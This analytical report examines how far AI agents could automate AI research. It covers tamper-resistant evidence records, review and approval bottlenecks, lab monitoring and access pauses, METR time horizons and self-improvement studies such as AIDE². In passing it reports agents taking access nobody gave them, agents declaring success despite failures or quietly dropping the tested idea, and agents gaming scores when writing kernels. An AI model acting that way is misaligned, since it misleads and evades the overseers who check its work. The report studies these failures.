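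Xia and Wang argue that an agent shouldn't control the record of whether its own claims are true, because it could rewrite the record to support them. Their system, ResearchLoop, keeps claims and evidence in a repository outside the agent's context. Each task specifies the question to address, the files the agent may change and the evidence it must produce. A claim can be planned, admitted, blocked, contradicted or forbidden, and an agent can't promote its own claim to "admitted". A fixed program checks whether the required evidence exists. Agents may mark old evidence as invalid but can't erase it, and unresolved failures carry over to the next round of research.

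This makes mistakes easier to trace, but it doesn't prevent all of them. The program checks for required items, such as a report of the run, so a badly designed experiment with complete paperwork could still pass. Xia and Wang leave it to people or the system's rules to decide what evidence is enough.

Mistakes are hardest to undo once they are in a model's weights. Liao's group wants every training example derived from a faulty record to be removed when the record is withdrawn, which it considers an open problem in database design. Even a perfect solution would not fix a model that had already trained on those examples. The laboratory would have to train the mistake away or retrain the model from an earlier version. It therefore makes sense to require better evidence before putting a finding into the weights than before putting it in a note.

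### From a finding to the next model

Suppose an agent has found a filter that helps small models and has kept sound records. The filter still has to get through review, merging, a large-scale test, the training run, safety evaluation and release inside the company.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge into the shared codebase. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Work queues for human review, but there is also a queue before anyone decides what to work on, because staff have far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

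Other software companies have run into the same problem. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, comparing early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents led firms to write 30 percent more code and submit 23 percent more changes for review. But the number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent more changes back for revision. Pieces of work did not seem to have become larger, so a change in size probably does not explain the result.

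A leading AI laboratory may review code faster than a typical firm, and a better filter is worth more than a typical software update. Still, the study suggests that the volume of AI-written code is a poor measure of how much reaches the next model. In Burtsev's terms, agents can raise the potential gain while operational closure falls.

Once the filter is merged, the laboratory has to find out whether it works at scale. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) treats pre-training, when a model first learns from a huge body of text, as relatively hard for agents to improve, because testing whether a change works on a large model is slow and expensive. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies what would happen if 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replaced each employee.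 They concluded that computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck even then. If a laboratory has hundreds of promising changes but can run only a few large tests, somebody has to choose which changes to test.

Someone also has to approve the training run, and at OpenAI people still make this decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. As of August 18, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while staff ran smaller ones to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Any improvement due to enter the largest run had to wait too.

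Safety evaluation now happens during training as well as after it. OpenAI requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it covers. Safety checks therefore take up chips that research agents could use, and they also lengthen the time it takes to finish a model.

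The last step, letting the new model work inside the company, can be reversed. In a limited deployment of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI noticed problems that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests based on what had happened, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access. During the pause, researchers who had planned to use the model would have had to go back to an older one.

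This path largely determines how fast the loop can run. Suppose a filter takes 20 days to develop, 10 to review, 60 for a large test and a training run, and 10 to pass safety evaluation and reach researchers. If agents cut development to two days, the whole path still takes 82 days, down from 100. Anthropic compares the problem to Amdahl's law in computing, under which the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole.

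A long training run does less harm than an overloaded review queue, though. Hundreds of improvements can enter the same run, so a longer run delays their benefits but doesn't limit their number. But if agents submit 150 changes a week and reviewers can handle only 100, after ten weeks 500 changes are waiting and a new one waits another five weeks. Some will be out of date before anyone looks at them. A laboratory can fix this by hiring reviewers, submitting fewer and better changes, or letting AI approve more of them. The last option works only if the AI's checks are reliable.

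### Access that someone can withdraw

Agents at the leading laboratories work through accounts, budgets and permissions that the company grants. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of agent inference a day at list prices, and the top tenth by usage were using more than $7,000. Managers can cut even budgets this large. Agents have sometimes taken access that nobody gave them, but a loop that depended on this would last only until someone noticed and stopped it.

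After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the affected workloads one by one to decide which could resume. In mid-August, many workloads involving Astra were still paused, and the company was moving safety research to the new environment first. The restrictions caused substantial delays, but OpenAI could impose them without the agents' cooperation because it controlled the machines.

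Governments can also withdraw access to models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing unspecified national security concerns. A laboratory abroad could have lost the models its agents ran on even if it had paid its bills and followed every rule. A laboratory could protect itself from this kind of order by holding its own copy of a model's weights, though it would still need chips and electricity to run the model.

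Access on these terms isn't durable, but a loop could still be autonomous while the access lasts, depending on what happens when nobody intervenes. If permissions continue until someone withdraws them and budgets renew automatically, agents could keep producing successors after the last researcher had left. OpenAI's loop would instead stop at the first large run that nobody approved.

Good records limit what a team loses when a laboratory suspends its project. The project's files and weights normally remain, so agents can resume once they have access again. A team with a well-kept folder or an experience graph would lose little more than time, but a project that existed mainly in the contexts of running agents would have to start again.

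As in the earlier example of a laboratory with 200 researchers, progress can accelerate even if people must approve each new model. Suppose approval takes two weeks per model, and the rest of the work takes 24 weeks for the first model, 12 for the second and six for the third. The full turns of the loop then take 26, 14 and 8 weeks. If each model brings at least as large a percentage improvement as the last, progress is accelerating. However, approval's share of the time rises from 8 to 25 percent, and no turn can take less than two weeks. Approval would eventually limit the acceleration, but a great deal of progress could happen before then.

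Requiring people to check every change would limit the loop much sooner, because the number of changes grows with the number of agents. A laboratory that wants to move fast therefore has a reason to let AI review individual changes and require human approval only for training runs and releases. People could still stop the loop, but they would know less about what they were approving.

Using that power in one place may not slow the whole laboratory much. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026, experiments on other models took up about 85 percent of the capacity that experiments on Astra had lost.

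## How long can agents work reliably?

If a laboratory asks people to approve only training runs and releases, its agents have to work alone in between, possibly for weeks. Whether that is practical depends on how often the agents fail and how soon anyone notices. The best-known measure of how often they fail is METR's time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*.

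### Measuring difficulty in human hours

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests agents on tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. To measure how long a task takes a person, METR has skilled contractors attempt it as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then tries each task several times, a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and staff check suspicious passes for cheating.

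METR fits a curve to the results, which METR (2026) gives in a form equivalent to

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / h)^β)

Here h is the 50 percent horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time, and β describes how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). An agent with a 50 percent horizon of eight hours has an 80 percent horizon of two hours if β is 1, but only half an hour if β is 0.5.

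A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can run. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The contractors also come to each task with little background, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could. A long task must also consist of connected work, so METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

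| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | March 2026 |
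| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | May 2026 |

The January estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). They predate the correction of a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a quarter. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and those for Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

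Between 2019 and 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached half that, and she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

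### Why the longest tasks are hard to measure

Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR used for these estimates take a person 16 hours or more, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Only 31 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

Both kinds of figure are noisy. METR calculates that 80 percent of individual contractors' times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of the estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the list are likely to be ones whose length somebody overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. A few tasks can also change a model's horizon substantially. Without the tasks that METR has made public, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to just over seven, mostly because the model did unusually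 well on a handful of public optimisation problems.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

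Doubling the time a task takes humans may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The underlying ability could be accelerating even if the time horizon doubles at a steady rate.

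### How errors accumulate

An agent on a long task has more chances to make a mistake that ruins it. Suppose the chance of such a mistake is the same in every hour of work, with task length measured by how long a human would take. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing a 16-hour task then has a 4.2 percent chance of failing in each hour. It would have a 99 percent chance of finishing a 14-minute task, an 80 percent chance of finishing a task of about 5 hours, and an 18 percent chance of finishing a 40-hour task.

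The measured 80 percent horizons are shorter than this model predicts. Opus 4.6 has a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, so its 80 percent horizon should be 3.9 hours, but METR's curve puts it at little more than one hour. Taken literally, the same curve would put the 99 percent horizon at under a minute. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

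Part of the gap comes from how METR fits the curve. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only by making the whole curve shallower. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50 percent horizon fell to nine hours and the 80 percent horizon rose to more than two. With a 50 percent horizon of nine hours, a constant failure rate would predict an 80 percent horizon of 2.9 hours, so the change removed most of the gap. Errors in the task lengths also tend to lower the 80 percent horizon.

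The rest probably reflects differences between tasks of the same length. For tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Many failures therefore happen because the agent lacks something the task requires, not because bad luck builds up over the hours. The agent would lack it on a shorter version of the task too.

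### What checks and retries can do

Research agents rarely have to get everything right the first time. Take the agent with the 16-hour horizon and a 16-hour task, and suppose a test after each hour of work can trigger one fresh attempt at that hour. If the test never rejects good work, and any mistake it misses ruins the task, the agent's chance of success depends on how many mistakes the test catches:

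| Mistakes caught | Chance of finishing the task correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Half | 70% |
| 80% | 85% |
| All | 97% |

With a perfect test, the agent does about 4 percent more work and almost always succeeds. If the test catches 80 percent of mistakes, even unlimited retries would raise its chance of success only from 85 to 87 percent, because nearly all the remaining failures come from mistakes the test missed.

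Retries also work only if the failures are partly random. If an agent has a 50 percent chance of success on every attempt at any task, four independent attempts give it a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An agent that always succeeds at a third of tasks, always fails at another third and has a 50 percent chance on the rest also succeeds half the time on a single attempt, but four attempts raise that only to 65 percent. To get past two thirds, a laboratory would need a better model, a different agent or a person.

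### Success on real research tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, unlike much of the work in a laboratory. OpenAI has estimated how often its agents complete tasks that its researchers give them. In October 2026, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent.

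Success also depends heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of research tasks and excluded those with uncertain outcomes, though it changed its method for the November figures. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could make agents look more reliable than they are, because a subtle mistake in an analysis is less likely than a program crash to produce a clear outcome. People had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the six months before the September report.

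OpenAI cautions that the trend is hard to interpret because researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 79 percent of monitoring tasks and 25 percent of serving-code tasks, and never improve. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 52 percent. If they learn what agents do well and make monitoring four fifths of the total, it rises to 68 percent. The trend could also understate improvement, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder problems. A laboratory could separate changes in ability from changes in delegation by running old and new models on the same sample of past tasks.

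Doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate of OpenAI's agents less than a constant failure rate would predict. If an agent has a 46 percent chance of completing a three-hour task, a constant failure rate would give it a 21 percent chance of completing a six-hour one, but OpenAI estimated 35 percent for its longer group. As with METR's tasks, this suggests that many failures have little to do with length, though researchers may also choose more carefully which long tasks they hand over.

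Naam (2026) uses the internal data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He calculates that, at 80 percent success, horizons based on METR's data are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. His figures imply an 80 percent horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI.

The size of that gap is uncertain. Naam inferred the METR horizons from ECI scores, and some of the tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible for anyone. Delegated tasks also often require knowledge of the company's systems that METR's contractors never needed. But METR, too, has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks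 from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Four attempts at a research paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine-learning project from an idea to a finished paper with as little human help as possible, three of which failed. Agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, planned the experiments and evaluated the results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the paper.

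In one of the failures, the agent was supposed to combine two published methods for planning in a simulated world, but it hit time limits after 1 percent of the training steps. It treated the slow training as an error and rewrote the program to use a simpler, standard method, which removed the idea the experiment was meant to test. In another project, a single error in reproducing an earlier system led to one simplification after another. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift, and it contributed to all three failures.

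Agents also fell back on whatever was common in their training data. One agent was told to search for the latest version of a software library, but it skipped the search and installed a familiar version. Others lost track of earlier decisions and replaced the experiment settings specified in the plan with made-up ones. Agents sometimes declared success despite obvious failures.

The fourth project produced a paper on why a plausible way of detecting attempts to get around a model's safety training doesn't work. A conference for papers with AI systems as first authors accepted 48 of 254 submissions, including this one. Trehan and Chopra estimate that AI did at least 95 percent of the experimental design, execution and writing. But people chose the four ideas after consulting the researchers whose papers the ideas drew on, and edited the drafts to tone down overoptimistic claims.

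People also stopped most of the failing experiments, so the agent meant to decide what to do after a failure rarely did so. If no one had been watching, some of these projects might have produced a finished paper about an experiment that was never run.

The models in this study are now old. METR originally put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that ran the experiments, at just under two hours. If its failure rate were constant and it could not retry, such a model would have less than one chance in a million of completing a project that takes a person 40 hours. Yet one project in four succeeded, which shows how much the odds improve when agents can rerun failed steps and people can abandon bad ones.

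### Longer runs

Newer agents have worked productively for much longer. AiScientist, the team of agents with a shared folder, was still improving its entry in one machine-learning competition after 23 hours. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, Claude agents worked for a combined 800 hours and did far better than the human researchers.

Both results show that agents can make progress for a long time without help, but not that they can do so without mistakes. In each case, agents could try a change, see a score and keep the change only if it helped, so a failed attempt wasted little more than the compute it used. The 800 hours are also the agents' combined total. By METR's definition, they are closer to many shorter tasks than to one 800-hour task.

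OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with a 35 percent success rate on shorter tasks if the system can do some but not most multi-day tasks, or if people help it during them.

METR's evaluations suggest that agents are improving faster at work with a clear score than at work without one. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found them too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's ability. On a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several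 weeks. Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's successor, did substantially better than Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers, but METR (2026) still thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one of these tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the evaluations and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A loop without human researchers would need agents that can design useful evaluations, because each new generation of models needs harder tests.

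### How much reliability a loop needs

A laboratory can use quite unreliable agents if it can detect their failures cheaply. Suppose an attempt to speed up a program costs $20, testing it costs $1, and one attempt in twenty works. Each improvement then costs $420 on average, which is trivial if the improvement makes a large training run even slightly cheaper. The agent doesn't have to succeed half the time, as long as the test is sound and some attempts succeed.

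Higher reliability matters more when people have to do the checking. Suppose a researcher spends 15 minutes explaining a three-hour task to an agent and 30 minutes checking the result, then does the task herself if the agent has failed. At March's success rate of 23 percent, delegating takes her slightly longer on average than doing the task herself. At October's 46 percent, it saves her about 38 minutes. Under these assumptions, delegating saves time once the success rate exceeds 25 percent, and a modest gain in reliability around that point could change how a laboratory works.

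Undetected failures do much more damage than detected ones. Suppose 200 changes by agents go into a training run, and any harmful mistake among them would spoil the resulting model. For a 90 percent chance of a good model, no more than about one change in 1,900 can contain such a mistake. With a constant failure rate, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would be that reliable only on tasks of about 44 seconds. If tests caught 99 percent of the harmful mistakes before the run, each change could be a 75-minute task. Real training runs can tolerate more mistakes, since most do only minor damage and engineers can return to an earlier checkpoint. But tests may miss the same mistake in many changes, especially if agents copy each other's shortcuts.

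When agents wrongly abandon a good research direction, no program crashes and no score falls, so such errors could weaken the feedback for years without stopping the loop.

An autonomous loop also has to survive failures that its own agents can't repair, such as a corrupted codebase with no usable backup or a security breach that leads someone to shut the agents down. Suppose the chance of such a failure is 1 percent a week and each new model takes 26 weeks. The loop has a 77 percent chance of producing its next model, but only a 35 percent chance of producing four in a row. Keeping a few people on call to restart the loop could remove much of that risk, but the loop would no longer be fully autonomous.

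## Do improved parts make a better improver?

Even a very reliable agent could produce a long series of improvements without speeding up research. For the improvements to compound, each improved system also has to be better than its predecessor at producing the next one. Researchers have begun to test whether this happens on a small scale, mostly with agents that rewrite their own software.

### A test for recursive gain

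Suppose a coding agent solves 40 percent of a set of problems. It rewrites its own code, and this successor solves 50 percent. The successor then rewrites itself, and the new version solves 56 percent. The second rewrite gained less, but the successor may not be worse at rewriting, since a better agent is probably harder to improve. To find out, one could give the original agent and the successor $1,000 each to spend on rewriting the successor's code, then test both results on new problems. If the original agent's version solves 53 percent and the successor's solves 56 percent, the successor is the better improver.

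*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses the term "swap test" for a comparison between an improver, the procedure that proposes changes to a system, and its successor. Both must start from the same system and have the same budget, and the tasks in the final comparison must have played no part in choosing the changes. The successor would count as better if it made a larger gain, or the same gain for less money.

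A higher benchmark score doesn't pass this test, because it can have other causes. One is luck. If an agent tries 100 rewrites that are all as good as the original, and each measured score is typically off by two points, the best will look about five points better. A laboratory might also have got the same gain by spending the same money on a wider search with the original agent. And a real gain may be limited to the agent's tasks. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gets better at writing poetry, which wouldn't necessarily help it change its own code.

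Few studies have properly tested whether improved parts make a better improver. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies, 90 of which applied the label "recursive self-improvement" to their own systems. Of those 90, 60 percent tested the final system on tasks not used to select changes, and only 22 percent checked two or more reruns of the whole loop. Twenty-six studies claimed to have produced a better improver. Most of these reported some related comparison, such as one run in which the improver could change and another in which it stayed fixed. But the improvers in the two runs soon work on different systems, so the comparison can't isolate the improver's contribution. Only four studies compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with matched budgets.

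### What self-improving systems change

In their survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, Chen and colleagues (a different group) sort the research by which part of a system improves:

| What changes | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in use | An agent edits its own instructions, tools or memory | 393 |
| Weights | A model trains on answers that it wrote | 340 |
| The evaluator | A system revises the judge or criteria that define "better" | 318 |
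| The research process | Agents propose ideas and run experiments | 139 |

The other 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. The counts are approximate, because one person classified the papers, mostly with keyword rules.

The survey also sorts systems by how far people remain involved. In some, a person reviews every change. In others, an automatic signal such as a test suite decides which changes to keep, while people audit the results and control deployment. In a closed loop, nobody reviews the changes. Nearly all the papers fall into the middle group, and closed loops are rare in every category. The survey identifies closed loops that also rewrite their own evaluators as the greatest safety concern, since nothing outside the system would then determine what counts as an improvement.

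Neither way of sorting shows whether an improver has improved. An agent could edit its harness a hundred times without human review and still choose edits by the same procedure it started with.

### Programs that search for better programs

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a well-known theoretical design from 2003, is a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was worthwhile. Such proofs are almost never practical, so later systems try a change and measure the result.

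AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to write candidate programs and an automatic evaluator to score them. It has improved algorithms and hardware designs, and some of its discoveries feed back into the infrastructure used to build AI. But *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a system that improves outputs. The evaluator is fixed, and a faster algorithm for another problem doesn't show that AlphaEvolve has become better at searching for programs.

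The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, searches for better versions of the agent itself. It starts with one coding agent, which writes modified versions of itself. The system tests each version on programming problems, stores it in an archive, and chooses versions from the archive to modify next. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 problems that guided the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark.

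Rewriting an agent is a programming job, so an agent that programs better should also be better at rewriting itself. This makes it reasonable to expect the Darwin Gödel Machine to pass a swap test in coding, but it doesn't replace running the test. The argument also doesn't extend to other kinds of work, and people wrote the fixed procedure that decides what the agent should change next.

Zhang and colleagues, who include the lead developer of the Darwin Gödel Machine, removed that restriction. Their hyperagents combine the code that does the task and the code that proposes changes in one program, and they can edit all of it. The underlying language model stays the same. In one experiment, agents predicted whether a conference would accept a paper. After 100 rounds, hyperagents were right 71 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to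 the task and 63 percent for an existing reviewing agent. The difference from the adapted version wasn't statistically significant. The unadapted version typically scored zero.

### Eight days of AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to an agent that does AI research. The system, AIDE², has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives code, a score to raise and a fixed dollar budget that must cover both its tokens and the cost of running its programs. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's own code.

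Each rewritten agent then works through a set of tasks: training models, solving hard combinatorial problems and improving the harnesses of other agents. Its grade is its average score on data it never sees. If the grade beats the best so far, the outer agent edits that version next. Every version has the same budget, so a higher grade means better results for the same money.

The outer agent worked for eight days without human help and proposed 99 rewrites. Seven of them set a new best grade, raising it from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that engineers at Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two more complete runs produced two and four successful rewrites.

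A good engineer might have made many of the changes. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so almost all of its attempts descended from a single first draft. The final version chooses among five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution. It also reads short summaries instead of its whole history, which makes its prompts up to about 50 times shorter. When a scoring script crashed every time a single test case failed, the agent repaired the script. Another change, a rule meant to avoid picking a solution with a lucky score, never affected which solution the agent picked.

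The gains carried over to four benchmarks not used in the search, where the final version matched or beat the human-built agent. One of these involved improving a physics-based weather model, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. The final version also cheated less when writing kernels, exploiting the score in 32 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for the original agent and 39 percent for the human-built one. However, progress wasn't steady, since the version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks.

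AIDE² therefore repeatedly produced a better research agent. But as Liu and colleagues point out, the outer agent that proposed the rewrites stayed the same throughout the main run. Five of the seven successful rewrites came in the first 50 steps, which is roughly what one would expect when a fixed improver works on an agent that is getting harder to improve.

### Rewriting harnesses and weights

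Changing the harness needs no training and works even on models whose weights are private. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a method in which a model uses records of its own failures to make limited edits to its harness. Pass rates rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The evaluator and the weights stayed fixed, and the paper doesn't present this as open-ended self-improvement.

Some of these gains are less reliable than they look. *RRSI* (2026), which introduced one of the high-token methods compared earlier, found that reusing the same tasks can reward changes that fit only those tasks, benefit from noise or add needless complexity. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) found that changes to a harness often help an agent solve some additional tasks while causing it to fail others it could do before. A rise from 50 to 55 solved tasks could mean five new successes, or 15 new successes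 and ten new failures.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, built MetaRSI-v1, a system that can also change a model's weights. It can improve a model by producing training data from the model's own attempts, editing the harness, or training the weights, and a scheduler decides which to do next. The model being improved plays every role, including scheduler, and the only outside help is the benchmark's check on whether an answer is right.

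They tested it on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with four benchmarks in programming, science and mathematics, averaging five runs. With equal budgets, one round of improvement had these effects on the model's average score:

| Method | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Producing data only | 2.8 |
| Training the weights only | 3.9 |
| Editing the harness only | 6.6 |
| All three in a fixed order | 7.3 |
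| All three, with the scheduler choosing | 10.9 |

The weights seem to have been harder to improve than the harness, at least with this budget and a light form of training that adjusts a small number of added parameters. But weight changes don't take up space in the model's context, and they still work if someone replaces the harness. The trained model's 3.9-point gain on the benchmarks doesn't show that it was better at training its successor.

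### Did the improvers improve?

The teams behind hyperagents, AIDE² and MetaRSI-v1 each compared an earlier improver with a later one from a common start:

| System | Starting point | Length | Earlier improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | A simple maths grader that scored 0 | 50 rounds | gained 0 | gained 0.62 |
| AIDE² | The research agent from step 47 | 50 steps | reached 0.782 | reached 0.780 |
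| MetaRSI-v1 | The model after one round | 1 round | gained 4.9 points | gained 7.2 points |

Evolved hyperagents were much better at improving agents, even in a new field. Zhang and colleagues took improvers that had evolved while working on paper reviews and rewards for training robots, and had them build an agent that grades solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The improvers couldn't change themselves during the test. The later improvers had learned to record which changes had worked and why, and these habits helped in the new field. Transferring only the evolved task code gave a gain of just 0.10, so most of the benefit came from the improver.

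However, the starting grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so much of the 0.62 may reflect how quickly the improvers found and fixed a basic fault. When Zhang and colleagues began with a good existing grader instead, 200 rounds raised its accuracy on the full benchmark only from 56.1 to 60.1 percent. Earlier experience also seems to have given the hyperagents more of a head start than a lasting advantage. In a longer test that let them keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64 percent and those without it reached 61, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

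The AIDE² result was inconclusive. Srikanth and colleagues had the agent from step 47 run the outer loop three times and compared it with the human-built agent that had discovered it. The two agents ended with almost the same average grade. The discovered agent got close to its final grade after roughly 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-built one, which would be a substantial improvement if it held up. But results varied a lot between runs, and the group considered it too expensive to do enough runs to settle the question. They call this an "ignition test" because they think the loop can overcome diminishing returns only if discovered agents are better at running it.

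MetaRSI-v1 gives the clearest positive result. After the first round, Tan and colleagues made two copies of the improved system. The original improver worked on one copy, and a version that MetaRSI-v1 had revised after that round worked on the other with the same budget. The revised improver gained more on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 to 3.3 points. This comparison meets the main requirements of a swap test, but the final tasks came from the same benchmarks as the tasks that guided the search, so it gives little evidence about other kinds of work. It also excludes the budget for revising the improver. A laboratory would have to include that budget before concluding that it was getting improvements more efficiently, though it could spread it over many rounds.

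Tan and colleagues then continued both versions for five rounds. The model gained 26.2 points in total with revisions to the improver and 20.7 without them. The gain per round shrank in both versions. With revisions, it fell from 10.9 points in the first round to 7.2 in the second and 1.4 in the fifth, and the advantage over the original improver fell from 2.3 points in the second round to 0.7 in the fifth. Progress can therefore slow even as an improver gets better, if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the improver's ability to find them. In Burtsev's terms, frontier hardening would be outpacing the growth in gain.

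### Why gains in one part can stall

Each of these systems changes only some of the things that determine performance. Hyperagents, AIDE² and the harness-editing methods, for example, all keep the same language model, which limits what they can achieve however good the surrounding software becomes.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the problem with a simple equation. Suppose training a model requires two processes, each of which uses compute. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes, the efficiency of the whole, A, is given by

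1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

If A1 and A2 are both 1, each process uses one unit of compute, for a total of two units, and A is 0.5. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, the total falls to 1.1 units and A rises to 0.91. If AI reduces the second process's compute to zero, the first still uses one unit, so the overall efficiency, A, only doubles from 0.5 to 1.

Progress can still accelerate for a while before it stalls, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose AI can improve only the second process, and that process initially accounts for 90 percent of the cost. A 1 percent gain in its efficiency then raises overall efficiency by 0.9 percent, because the effect equals its share of the cost. Suppose also that the direct effect of current efficiency on new discoveries is 0.4, as in the earlier examples, and that 1 percent more overall efficiency leads AI to find 2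 percent more improvements to the second process. Overall efficiency accelerates if

0.4 + 2 × share − (1 − share) > 1

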